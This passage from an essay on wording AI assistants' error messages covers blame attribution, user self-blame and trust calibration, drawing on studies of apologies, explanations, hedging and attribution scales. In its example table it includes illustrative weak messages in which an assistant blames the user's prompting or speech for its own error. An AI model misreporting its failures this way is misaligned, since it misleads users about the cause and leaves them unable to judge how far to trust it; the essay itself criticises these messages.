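| It confused the items because English doesn't come naturally to agents | Joking | 3.81 | 3.68 |
| The engineers must have made an error in last night's update | Serious | 2.16 | 3.60 |
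| The engineers must have made an error, and it doesn't always know what they are up to | Joking | 1.92 | 3.49 |
| None, only "Let's try that again" | Neutral | 2.54 | 3.81 |

Participants liked the assistant that seriously accepted the blame significantly more than they liked any of the others. They were less willing to use the one that seriously blamed the engineers in its apology (3.24 out of 5) than the one that didn't apologize (3.81).

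However, the wordings differed in more than whom they blamed. The assistant that accepted the blame gave the real cause, that one word can mean two things. The one that blamed the engineers offered a guess about an update that had no obvious connection to bows. Participants may have preferred the explanation that better fitted what they had just seen. No version blamed the user, so the experiment can't show what harm that would have done.

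How well an apology works can depend on whether it accepts blame and how human-like the assistant seems. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, Kim and Song (2021) had 193 people make 40 investment choices with advice from an AI agent, which lost their trust partway through and then apologised. The human-like agent had a picture of a person and called itself "I", while the machine-like one had a picture of a computer and called itself an algorithm. Accepting the blame repaired trust better than pointing to an outside cause when the agent was human-like, but the reverse was true when it was machine-like.

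The stability of the cause may explain this difference. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that people expect a human-like agent to adapt but may assume that a machine's competence is fixed. A fault inside the machine would then look permanent, while people could still hope that an outside cause would change. Assistants that converse fluently and say "I" are presumably closer to the human-like agent, but a ticket machine that shows a plain error message may not be.

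The best evidence about language models comes from *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered experiment, in which the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data. They showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot let down a user called Alice. It gave her the wrong time for a reservation, cited a research paper that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching when she had said she liked solving problems. Participants chose between pairs of apologies. The types were a bare "I'm sorry", one that added an explanation, and one that added sympathy for the trouble caused, each followed by the same correction.

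Participants generally preferred the explanatory apology, most clearly for the reservation, where the chatbot explained that it hadn't accounted for a time difference. For the invented paper, no type of apology was significantly more popular than another after correction for multiple comparisons. For the career advice, participants preferred sympathy. The explanation there mentioned stereotypes in the chatbot's training data, which some participants took as an excuse. Across the three scenarios, about 12 per cent of those who rejected an explanatory apology complained of excuses or shifted blame, and 19 per cent complained of unnecessary information.

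Participants also disagreed about who could be responsible for a chatbot's actions. About 39 per cent described chatbots as program code that can't act for itself, while 31 per cent pointed to the people who build or use them. Ashktorab and colleagues note that participants distinguished between the code, the programmers and the company. An assistant that uses "I" to take all the blame may therefore sound odd to someone who thinks only its maker can be responsible.

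The shopping experiment seems to be evidence against mentioning the maker, but its assistants described the engineers as other people who had let everyone down. A maker can instead accept responsibility by writing "we". A reasonable rule would be to use "I" for what the assistant did and "we" for what the maker decided, as in "I booked the 18th. We hadn't set me up to ask which Friday you meant." None of these experiments tested that wording.

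The students with the robot, the shoppers and the people judging Alice's chatbot reported what they liked, trusted or preferred, but the researchers didn't measure whether these participants blamed themselves. The people judging Alice's conversations had no reason to feel guilty, yet they attributed the wrong reservation time to the user in about 12 per cent of their comments on it.

### When the user did make a mistake

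Wenzel and Kaufman deal with self-blame more directly in *Designing for Harm Reduction*. They interviewed 16 multilingual people in Pittsburgh who had had bad experiences with voice assistants. One man described how his grandmother's calls kept reaching the wrong people. The family assumed that the phone worked and pressed her to say the commands properly, but when they visited, they found that she had been saying them correctly. Another man had tried to order Indian spices by both their English and Hindi names, and wondered whether he needed accent training.

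The researchers asked participants to write the error messages they would like to receive. Many messages attributed the error to the assistant's hearing. One began "I might have misheard you" and then offered the closest matches. Wenzel and Kaufman drew on such messages and earlier research in psychology to derive a guideline they call blame redirection, under which the explanation should describe the assistant's fault "rather than any fault of the user, be it real or contrived".

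The sentence most naturally means that a designer should never mention a user's mistake, even a real one, but it could also mean that the designer may invent a fault for the assistant. The difference hardly matters for the people in the study, because their assistants really did keep mishearing them, but it matters for a user who means the 11th and types "the 18th". If the assistant falsely replies "Sorry, I got the date wrong", the user has no reason to check the date next time. A user who scrolls up and sees that they typed "the 18th" will also have reason to doubt the assistant's next explanation.

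Polite lies between people don't do quite the same harm. Someone who claims to be ill to avoid a date usually hopes not to be asked again, whereas an assistant's maker wants the user to ask again and get a better result.

An assistant can admit its part in a failure and still give the user something to change. If it writes, "'Next Friday' can mean the 11th or the 18th, and I should have asked," the user learns that the phrase is risky without being told they made a mistake. This approach works whenever both sides contributed to the failure. It also achieves most of what blame redirection is meant to do, because it assigns fault only to the assistant.

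If the mistake was entirely the user's, the assistant has nothing to admit, but its message can still describe what happened without judging the user. For example, it could say, "You asked for the 18th, so I booked the 18th. Your calendar shows dinner on the 11th. Shall I look for a table then?" The user will probably realise that they mistyped and may feel some regret, but they can easily avoid the slip next time, so sparing them this mild self-blame doesn't justify a false explanation.

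Wenzel and Kaufman published their guideline on blame redirection without testing it. They called for an experiment to compare messages that follow their guidelines with similar messages that don't, but none seems to have appeared since. The 2025 experiment with Alice's chatbot doesn't make that comparison, because none of the chatbot's apologies blamed her. For now, the guideline rests on 16 people's experiences and on psychological research about how people cope with prejudice.

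One reason to keep messages plain is that some participants in the same study disliked the idea of warm personal remarks from a company's product. One called them "very agitating". Wenzel and Kaufman do recommend occasional affirmations, such as a compliment on the user's taste in music, and cite research suggesting that these work best when people don't notice their purpose. A compliment that relies on this is also hard to reconcile with an honest explanation.

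### Lasting or passing

A message should present a cause as temporary only when it is. The retraining programmes might suggest presenting every cause this way, since people keep more hope when they think a cause will pass. But if an assistant never recognises a certain name, "I'm having a little trouble at the moment" encourages the user to repeat it. Each repeat fails and gives the user more reason to blame themselves.

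An assistant seems able to admit a lasting fault without losing much goodwill if it describes the fault plainly. The most popular apology in the shopping experiment included the admission "From time to time, I have difficulty distinguishing between homonyms", which is a continuing weakness rather than a passing problem like last night's update. The result doesn't show that people prefer lasting causes, because the two apologies also differed in whom they blamed.

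Promises to improve raise a similar problem. The philosopher Nick Smith, whose work Ashktorab and colleagues used as the basis for their types of apology, lists a commitment to reform among twelve typical features of a full apology between people. A chatbot's "I'll be more careful next time" is empty if nothing from the conversation carries over to the next one. "From now on I'll show you the full date before I book" is a better promise, provided the chatbot's maker has made that change.

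A designer should describe the user's part in a failure as a single act or a particular phrase, never as a trait. "You often give unclear dates" might be accurate for some users, but it encourages them to think "I never communicate clearly". "The phrase 'next Friday' has two meanings" gives the same useful information and applies to everyone who types it. The ambiguity is lasting, but it belongs to the language, and any user can avoid it by giving a date.

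### What the user can do next

People may soon stop asking for explanations that don't help them. Amazon introduced a feature that lets people ask Alexa why it did something. *User-friendly Explanatory Dialogues* (Alizadeh, Pins and Stevens, 2023) reports early findings on the feature from a project with 33 German households. *Voice Assistants' Accountability through Explanatory Dialogues* (Alizadeh, Tolmie and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by the same group, followed 19 households for 19 months.

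Alexa's explanations of its own behavior were often single replies that barely reflected the situation. Over time, people dealt with errors in other ways, such as switching the device off, instead of asking what had gone wrong. The study had no comparison group with better explanations, so it can't prove that these replies caused the change. But its long duration makes it valuable, because most experiments on wording record a reaction to one message within minutes.

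Alizadeh and colleagues ran role-playing workshops and recommend a dialogue in which the assistant responds to the user's mood and circumstances. If the user is standing outside a restaurant, the assistant might find another table first and explain the two meanings of "next Friday" later. A short message with an optional "Why did this happen?" would also suit the people in the apology experiment who complained of unnecessary information. Participants who most wanted to understand and control chatbots were more likely to choose the explanatory apologies, so they would probably select it.

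The suggested next step should ask the user for as little as possible. Several of Wenzel and Kaufman's participants wanted the assistant to say which part of a request it had missed. If it hears that someone wants a reminder about lunch but misses the time, it can ask "For what time?" instead of making them repeat everything. These participants also liked being offered a choice, such as 10 a.m. or 10 p.m. With either kind of question, the assistant treats the problem as a gap in its own understanding, and the user can easily answer correctly.

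Other suggestions can also imply a cause that the message doesn't name, as advice to rephrase does. A designer can test a suggestion by asking what would have to be true for it to help, and should cut it if the diagnosis doesn't support that.

The right suggestion also changes as attempts fail, because each failure makes a lasting cause more likely. As an invented example, suppose half of a voice assistant's misunderstandings come from passing noise, where repeating the request works 80 per cent of the time, and half come from names it can't recognise, where repeating works 5 per cent of the time. The first repeat will succeed in about 43 per cent of cases. If it fails, the chance of success drops to 18 per cent for a second repeat, and if that fails too, to 8 per cent for a third. "Please say that again" can therefore be sensible advice once, but after one failed repeat this assistant should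 offer another method, such as typing the name or choosing it from a list.

### Four messages

The table applies these choices to four failures, assuming the maker already knows the true cause. The wordings are illustrations, and nobody has tested them with users.

| True cause | Weak message | Improved message |
|---|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous and the assistant didn't ask | "Your request was unclear. Please be more specific." | "I booked the 18th. 'Next Friday' can also mean today, the 11th, and I should have asked. Shall I look for a table nearby tonight?" |
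| The assistant recognises the user's accent poorly | "Sorry, I didn't catch that. Please speak more clearly." | "I keep mishearing this name. That's a fault in my speech recognition, so saying it again may not help. Tap the person you want to call: Angela, Anjali or Anya." |
| The maker's booking service is down | "Something went wrong. Check your connection and try again." | "Our booking service has been down since 6.10 p.m., so I haven't booked anything. Your request and your connection are fine. I can tell you when it's working again, or you can phone the restaurant now." |
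| An agent planning a dinner for eight used the wrong prices | "I couldn't complete this correctly. Try giving me more detailed instructions." | "The total of £240 I gave you is wrong. I used the lunch menu, and dinner would cost £312. I haven't paid anything. Here is the dinner menu. Shall I look for somewhere cheaper?" |

For the ambiguous request, the weak message attributes the failure entirely to the user, while the improved one attributes it to the phrase and the assistant's failure to ask, both external to the user. The improved message presents the double meaning as a lasting fact about English, so the user knows to expect the problem again. By saying "I should have asked," the assistant accepts that it had control over the preventable part, and the user learns that giving a date would also work. The offer of a table tonight deals with the immediate problem, which the weak message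 does not address.

"Please speak more clearly" wrongly blames a recognition failure on the user's speech and wrongly implies that more effort will fix it. The improved message attributes the failure to the speech recognition, warns that the problem will probably last, and offers a method that doesn't depend on the user's voice. The user can control which name they tap, but only the maker can improve the recognition.

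It is harder to decide whether to mention the user's accent. Mentioning it could shift blame to the maker by showing the user that others have the same trouble. But Wenzel and Kaufman's participants were wary of remarks about their heritage from a company's product, and errors may already remind some users of stereotypes about their speech. The immediate message can safely leave the accent out, and the maker can publish its error rates for different accents where users can look them up.

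The weak message about the outage suggests that the fault may be in the user's home, and "try again" doesn't indicate when that might work. The improved version places the cause with the maker and says it is temporary, without promising a time the maker can't guarantee. It also doesn't call the outage unavoidable. A storm would be a good excuse in Weiner's sense only if the maker couldn't reasonably have prepared for it. The user can't repair the service, so the message offers a way to get a table without it.

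The request for more detailed instructions is perhaps the most misleading of the weak messages, since the agent chose the wrong menu on its own. It blames the user's prompting, which many users already suspect, for an error with an external cause. The improved version can identify the agent's mistaken step because the maker has confirmed the cause. One such error doesn't show whether the cause is lasting, so the message doesn't call it a one-off or promise that it won't recur. The link to the dinner menu gives the user some control, since they can check the new total there. How far they should trust the agent with the next dinner depends on how often it makes this kind of mistake, which they can't learn from a single apology.

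## Keeping trust in line with performance

When an assistant writes "I should have asked which Friday you meant", the user has less reason to feel foolish. The message will also affect whether the user lets the assistant book the next dinner. A user who stops blaming themselves but now trusts the assistant too much has replaced one false belief with another. Designers have to relieve users of blame they don't deserve without encouraging them to trust an assistant that still gets bookings wrong.

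In theory, a designer can tell a user in one message that a failure wasn't their fault and that it will probably happen again, because the locus of a cause affects self-esteem while its stability affects expectations. Weiner contrasts a person who turns down a date because they have flu with one who turns it down because they have married somebody else. Both causes lie outside the person who asked, but only the marriage makes it hopeless to ask again.

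### Blame and expectations can move separately

One of the people who judged Alice's chatbot separated anger from trust without being asked to. This participant told Ashktorab and colleagues that a single invented research paper wouldn't make them angry, but that they would probably give up on the chatbot because they would expect more mistakes. Similarly, participants' ratings of their anger and their wish to stop using the chatbot did not differ significantly between its three mistakes, but they were more willing to trust its next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented paper or the stereotyped career advice. They may have seen forgetting a time difference as a slip and inventing a source as a habit, but this is only an inference because the researchers didn't ask how lasting the causes seemed.

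People tend to see a machine's failures as more lasting than a person's. Belanche, Casaló and colleagues (*Robots or frontline employees?*, 2020) had 331 Americans read about a hotel receptionist who was either a robot or a human. After good service, both groups were equally sure the hotel would perform the same way again (6.38 out of 7). After bad service, those who read about the robot were more sure the bad service would recur than those who read about the human (6.21 against 5.68).

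In a second experiment, participants read about a waiter who made a mistake and rated how likely it was to happen again. The average rating was 6.25 for a robot that only followed routines, 5.94 for a robot that supposedly learned from experience and 5.43 for a human. Judging by the published averages and spreads, the difference between the two robots is borderline statistically significant. Belanche and colleagues advise companies to tell customers that their robots learn from failures. This is good advice if the robots do learn, but otherwise customers will expect an improvement that won't happen.

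Calling a failure "a passing glitch" has the same drawback. Blaming the assistant instead of the user should lower trust, since the failure becomes evidence about the assistant's reliability. Calling the cause temporary cancels that effect, because a cause that has gone away won't affect the next request. The phrase is accurate for an outage that has ended. If the assistant regularly misreads "next Friday", the phrase clears users of blame but leaves them just as likely to miss a dinner because of a wrong date.

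It probably won't even keep their trust for long. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should recover from failures, reviews earlier research and reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate. Trust falls more sharply after a broken promise than after simpler attempts at repair, so it is risky for a maker to promise that a failure won't happen again without having fixed the cause.

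### What ten bookings should teach a user

A small calculation shows how much the perceived cause can matter. Suppose a user thinks that an assistant gets 80 per cent of bookings right, and holds this belief about as firmly as if they had seen 8 successes and 2 failures. The assistant then gets six of the next ten bookings right. If the user simply adds the new results to the old ones, their expectation becomes:

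expected success = (8 + 6) / (10 + 6 + failures counted against the assistant)

A user who counts all four failures against the assistant arrives at 14/20, or 70 per cent. One who counts two of them arrives at 14/18, or about 78 per cent. One who blames themselves for all four counts none and arrives at 14/16, or 87.5 per cent. Self-blame here raises trust from 80 to 87.5 per cent after a run in which the assistant failed four times out of ten, because the user still gives it full credit for the successes.

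If the assistant's true success rate is 60 per cent, all three users trust it too much. The user who counts every failure overestimates it only because they started with a favourable belief, and more experience will correct that. The other two will keep overestimating it, as the last column of the table shows. That column assumes that the assistant keeps succeeding 60 per cent of the time and that the users keep explaining its failures in the same way.

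| How the user explains the failures | Failures counted | Expected success after 10 bookings | After 100 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's bad at dates" | All | 70% | 62% |
| "Half were its fault and half were my slips" | Half | 78% | 76% |
| "I made a slip each time" | None | 87.5% | 97% |
| "It was a passing glitch each time" | None | 87.5% | 97% |

The last two rows are identical. A message that replaces "I made a slip" with "it was a glitch" changes whom the user blames but not what they expect. To lower trust to match the assistant's real performance, the message has to present a lasting weakness as lasting.

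The calculation assumes that the bookings are equally difficult and independent, that the assistant isn't improving, and that the user notices every failure. It also assumes that people either count a failure or ignore it. Real users would surely stop blaming glitches long before the fortieth failure. Some may blame a lasting trait of their own, such as being bad with technology. They would then expect their own requests to fail while still believing that the assistant works for everyone else.

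The comparison with 60 per cent also assumes that the assistant caused all four failures. If two of them happened because the user typed the wrong date, and the user won't do that again, then the assistant succeeded in six of the eight bookings that tested it, or 75 per cent. The user who expects 78 per cent is nearly right. Ignoring a failure is a mistake only when the user is wrong about its cause, so a designer can't set a sensible target for trust without knowing what caused the failures.

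These differences can change what people do. Suppose that phoning a restaurant takes 20 minutes and a wrong booking wastes two hours. Leaving the booking to the assistant saves time only if the assistant gets more than about 83 per cent of bookings right. Users who expect 70 or 78 per cent will phone. Those who expect 87.5 per cent will leave it to the assistant. At its true success rate, they will save the 20-minute call but lose an average of 48 minutes per booking.

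### Does taking the blame cost trust?

In the experiment that comes closest to testing this reasoning, an assistant that took the blame for a failure gained a little trust, although by this reasoning it should have lost some. Chen, Luo and Yin (2025), in *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, had 512 people in China read a consultation in which an AI doctor gave dubious advice about fish oil. The doctor then blamed either itself, for retrieving inaccurate information, or the user, for providing too little. Trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 out of 7 after the bad advice. It recovered to 3.99 when the doctor blamed itself and to 3.77 when it blamed the user.

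Nearly all of this difference came from participants who saw an ordinary chat window (3.96 versus 3.49). Among those who saw a human-like doctor, blaming the user made almost no difference (4.01 versus 4.06). Kim and Song found roughly the reverse with investment advice, where taking the blame worked better for the human-like agent. Neither pattern is therefore a safe basis for a design.

The result doesn't refute the argument about stability. The participants hadn't written the request, so they weren't blaming themselves to begin with, and neither message indicated whether the fault would last. The trust questions also covered whether the doctor cared about patients' health, so a doctor that blamed its patient may well have scored lower for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

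More worryingly, warm words raised trust in the same experiment. Some participants read a reassuring message in which the doctor called the user "dear friend" and promised to always be there. Others read a calm one with specific doses and links to further information. The reassuring message produced more trust (3.98 against 3.77), although it contained less checkable information. Similarly, the shoppers studied by Mahmood and colleagues rated an assistant that took the blame as more intelligent than the others, though all of them made the same mistake.

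A robot in a puzzle experiment also gained trust just by admitting something was wrong. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people solve shape puzzles with a robot that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or closed its gripper on nothing. Afterwards it carried on as if nothing had happened, said something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and apologised. When it named a misplaced or dropped piece, it also corrected the mistake.

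After these two kinds of failure, participants trusted the robot significantly more if it had admitted a fault. Trust was not significantly higher when the robot also named the cause and fixed the problem than when it made only a vague admission. Some of the extra trust was deserved, since a partner that notices its own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't. The admission may also have spared people some self-doubt. One participant said the misplaced piece "made me believe I was analysing the puzzle wrong". But participants were rating how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed, and the robot that made the vague admission was no better at placing pieces than the silent one.

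Making an assistant seem human may stop users from asking why it failed. *Artificial Normality*, by Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, argues that people regard a minor error as normal when a conversational agent seems human, because people make mistakes too. In two experiments that mostly supported this idea, users who saw the agent as more human were less inclined to look for the cause of an error, and the error reduced their satisfaction less. Such users have less occasion to blame themselves, but also less occasion to notice that the assistant always fails at the same thing.

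Much of the research on apologies treats any recovery of trust as a success. Chen and colleagues, for instance, define trust repair as any rise above the level just after the failure. By that measure, the best explanation might be a false one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that blamed external factors for a navigation failure regained more trust than one that gave any other reason. If an assistant gets only 60 per cent of bookings right, a fall in trust after a failure may be what the user needs, in which case a designer who reverses it makes things worse.

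### Explanations that come with an answer

An apology often comes with a corrected result, such as a new booking or a revised total, and the user has to decide whether to accept the new result. Many experiments have studied this decision. In most of them, the AI gives reasons for an answer that may be right or wrong, and the researchers measure how often people accept the right answers and the wrong ones.

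Tests of explanations had discouraging results before language models became common. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 people to judge beer and book reviews or answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Those who also saw which words had influenced the AI reached 88 per cent, which was not significantly different.

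On the beer reviews and the admission questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects cancelled out. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they had learned to rely on the AI less.

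Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong answers when checking takes too much effort. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze with help from an AI that was wrong one time in five. Highlighting the AI's route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, where checking without help was easier. In large mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. A written list of turns ("left, up, right"), which is tedious to follow, was no better than no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue wherever it had passed through a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers.

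However, the researchers had paired every wrong answer with a route that went through a wall, so anyone who looked closely could see the error. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer often has no such visible flaw. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) collected 12 explanations that chatbots had produced for wrong answers, and only three contradicted themselves.

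Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with a language model's response. The model answered half of the questions correctly. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model. The last column averages participants' accuracy over the model's right and wrong answers, so someone who always agreed with the model would score 50 per cent.

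| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, which is what a designer wants, though the gain was modest. The low scores are partly due to the questions, which the researchers chose because most people get them wrong.

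Contradictions also helped participants reject wrong answers. They accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers whose explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with a consistent explanation. For example, one response claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Designers can't rely on an assistant to contradict itself, but explanations that include figures to compare give users a chance to notice when it does.

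Explanations also reduced people's interest in asking follow-up questions. When the model was wrong, 65 per cent of participants said they were likely to ask one if it gave no explanation or sources, compared with 28 per cent if it gave an explanation. A fluent explanation of the "next Friday" error could likewise make a user less likely to check the replacement booking when they should.

Expressing doubt seems an obvious solution, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person. Confident wording has the opposite effect. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on about 65 per cent of confidently worded answers. From this and how often each model was confidently wrong, the researchers estimated the risk of someone relying on a wrong answer at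 nearly 10 per cent for GPT-4o and 40 per cent for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024.

But hedges are useful only if they appear where the model is likely to be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models hedged 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their right ones. A user who rejected every hedged answer would therefore avoid only about a quarter of the errors and lose one in nine of the right answers. Of the remaining answers, 40.2 per cent would still be wrong.

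### Trusting too little

Admitting faults can also lead people to reject good output. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), participants looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but once they saw it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Telling them why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

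An explanation therefore helped people who had become too suspicious of a good aid and harmed those who were rightly suspicious of a bad one. It apparently reassured both groups, since an error with a known reason seems less alarming. A user who reads "I confused two meanings of 'next Friday'" could likewise feel that the problem is now understood and so no longer matters. To judge whether it still matters, the user needs to know how often the assistant will make this mistake.

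Explanations don't always cure excessive distrust either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people kept avoiding an AI's advice even though it came with explanations, and notes that researchers have paid much less attention to this problem than to over-reliance. It could be common among users who have decided that assistants are useless or that they themselves are bad at using them. After an assistant mishandled one date, for example, they would no longer use it to set timers, which it does perfectly.

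### Correcting trust in both directions

Telling users which requests an assistant handles badly can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose that five of the ten bookings in the earlier example used vague phrases like "next Friday" and five gave a date, and that the assistant got one of the vague requests right and all five of the dated ones. A user who judges all bookings together ends up with 70 per cent trust in any booking. A user who learns that only the vague phrases cause trouble can keep a separate expectation for each kind of request. If both expectations start from the same 8 successes and 2 failures, trust falls to 9/15, or 60 per cent, for vague requests and rises to 13/15, or 87 per cent, for dated ones.

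The case for this remedy is mostly theoretical. The puzzle experiment provides slight support. Some participants saw the robot make the same mistake three times, while others saw it make three different mistakes. After the second failure, those who had seen the repeated mistake thought the robot was more intelligent than the others did. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust never differed significantly between the groups. None of these experiments compared a message that named a narrow weakness with one that didn't.

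After an assistant gets one vague request in five right, even the user who knows the scope still expects it to get 60 per cent right, because their earlier good impression counts twice as much as the five new bookings. Showing the user a success rate for each kind of task would correct this faster. If the maker's logs show that the assistant gets 20 per cent of such requests right, the user can adopt that figure at once instead of learning it through more failed bookings.

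Bansal and colleagues provide the closest evidence, since their participants did well with confidence scores. Some distrusted the AI when its confidence fell below a threshold they had set, usually between 80 and 100 per cent. But everyone who had the AI's help also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed. Each score also applied to a single answer, which makes it more useful than an average for a whole task when the AI's confidence is accurate.

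A success rate can also bring back the self-blame that the explanation was meant to remove. A user whose requests fail every day can take "I understand 95 per cent of requests" as confirmation that the assistant works for everyone else. If it understands only 70 per cent of requests from people with the same accent, this user needs to know that figure. Where rates differ between groups, makers should report them by group as well as by task.

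When the maker doesn't know the cause, the assistant can admit the failure without guessing at a reason. The vague admission in the puzzle experiment did about as well for trust as the specific one, so a maker has little to gain from inventing a cause. Giving no reason may still reduce trust too much, since people in the experiment with the camouflaged soldiers who got no reason for the errors distrusted even a reliable aid. A success rate could help here too, since the maker can know how often something fails without knowing why.

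Giving users a way to check an answer has the best evidence, because experiments have shown that it changes which answers people accept. The highlighted routes reduced acceptance of wrong answers in large mazes, and the links to sources did so for factual questions. However, the check has to be easy. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who did were right more often when the model was wrong (37.0 per cent against 24.2 per cent), though people who choose to open links may also be more careful in other ways.

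For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted plausible errors in a language model's answers to see which ones ended up in people's finished work. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), heavy reliers among the 77 participants often copied whole paragraphs without first understanding the task, and sometimes accepted false information despite hesitating over it. A link at the bottom of a message would do little to help such users.

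For the restaurant, the assistant could label the button "Book Friday the 18th", so that the user can't avoid checking the date. Models seldom reveal such assumptions on their own. When *Wrong with Confidence* left out what a question referred to, the models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context in only 27 of the 471 answers they attempted. The maker would therefore have to build this step into the assistant.

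Even this check can lead users to blame themselves. A user who presses "Book Friday the 18th" without reading it, and then turns up on the 11th, has a new reason to feel guilty because the booked date was on the screen. Two buttons, one for each Friday, would be safer because the user would have to choose a date and couldn't approve the assistant's guess out of habit.

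## Testing an explanation with users

Most of the messages and buttons proposed so far are untested, so a designer who adopts them should test them with users. An explanation works if users correctly understand what caused the failure, and then accept the assistant's good results and reject its bad ones. The designer should measure belief and behaviour separately, because a user can understand why one booking went wrong and still approve the next wrong one without reading it.

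### Asking users what caused the failure

The simplest measure is an open question right after the failure, such as "Why do you think this happened?", which doesn't suggest a cause. Two people who don't know which message each user saw then sort the answers into categories fixed in advance: something the user did, something about the user, the assistant, its maker, circumstances, or no idea. An answer such as "I was vague and it didn't ask" belongs in two categories.

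Short answers such as "I don't know how to talk to this thing" often don't show whether the user thinks the cause will last. Users can rate this themselves on the revised Causal Dimension Scale (McAuley, Duncan and Russell, 1992). They write down the cause in their own words, then rate it on 12 items, each a nine-point line between two opposite descriptions. *Exploring Perceptions of Control Within Offender Cognition and Recidivism Paradigms* (Lightning and Polage, 2022), which used the scale with 112 jail inmates, describes the scoring. Each of the four subscale scores is the sum of three items and ranges from 3 to 27. The original scale had a single subscale for controllability, but the revised one separates control by the person from control by others.

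The table shows scores for an invented user who gave that answer about talking to "this thing". High scores mean the cause is internal, lasting, or within the control of the person or group named.

| Subscale | Sample item, from 9 to 1 | The user's three ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locus of causality | "Inside of you" to "outside of you" | 8, 9, 7 | 24 |
| Stability | "Permanent" to "temporary" | 3, 2, 4 | 9 |
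| Personal control | "Manageable by you" to "not manageable by you" | 7, 6, 8 | 21 |
| External control | "Other people can regulate" to "other people cannot regulate" | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |

The middle of each subscale is 15. This user sees the cause as internal, temporary and within their control, so Weiner's theory predicts that they will feel guilty and try again. If someone wrote the same sentence but scored 24 for stability and 6 for personal control, the theory would predict shame. This user also scored low for external control, so if the assistant should have asked a question and didn't, they have overlooked its part in the failure.

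The items on external control mention only "other people", and users may not agree on whether that includes an assistant. Direct questions avoid this problem. In the questionnaire about a drone crash in *Give Me a Choice* (2024), participants answer separate questions about how far they and the system are to blame, and say whether they could have foreseen or prevented the crash. A designer could ask the same questions about the user, the assistant and the maker.

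The scale's reliability is uneven. Researchers usually measure reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 as people answer a subscale's items more consistently, and they generally look for at least 0.7. *Technology, attributions, and emotions in post-secondary education* used a modified version to ask students about their own computing failures. Luse and Burkman (2017), in *An Evaluation of Two Scales Used for Measuring Attribution*, gave the scale to 148 students in a course on computer security.

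| Subscale | Original tests | Computing failures, students on campus | Computing failures, online students | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locus of causality | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Stability | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| Personal control | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| External control | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Stability is measured least reliably, which is a problem because Weiner ties expectations to that dimension. The campus students' stability scores had a standard deviation of 5.82, so the typical error in one person's score is 5.82 × √(1 − 0.55), or 3.9 points. A 95 per cent range is about twice that in each direction, so the invented user's 9 could mean a true score anywhere from 3 to nearly 17. For personal control, the range is only about 5 points either way. Designers can therefore use the scale to compare the averages of large groups, but not to judge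 whether one particular user is about to give up.

Luse and Burkman also found that locus and external control correlated at 0.84, so the two subscales were measuring almost the same thing. Among the jail inmates the correlation was −0.31. The opposite signs may only mean that the two teams scored locus in opposite directions, but the difference in size is harder to explain. Luse and Burkman recommend developing a new scale, but their survey covered the use of security tools in general, while the existing scale is meant for a particular failure. *Measuring Causal Attributions for Success and Failure* compared the original scale with coded open answers and with ratings of listed causes, and the results generally favoured the scale. Since both methods have faults, it makes sense to use both and to be suspicious of any result that appears in only one.

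### Habits of explanation

Other questionnaires measure attribution style, a person's habitual way of explaining successes and failures. *Development of a questionnaire to measure computer-specific attributions* (Dickhäuser and Stiensmeier-Pelster, 2000) describes an early one for computing. Its alphas ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 among 175 students, and its scores were related to how people explained a specific situation.

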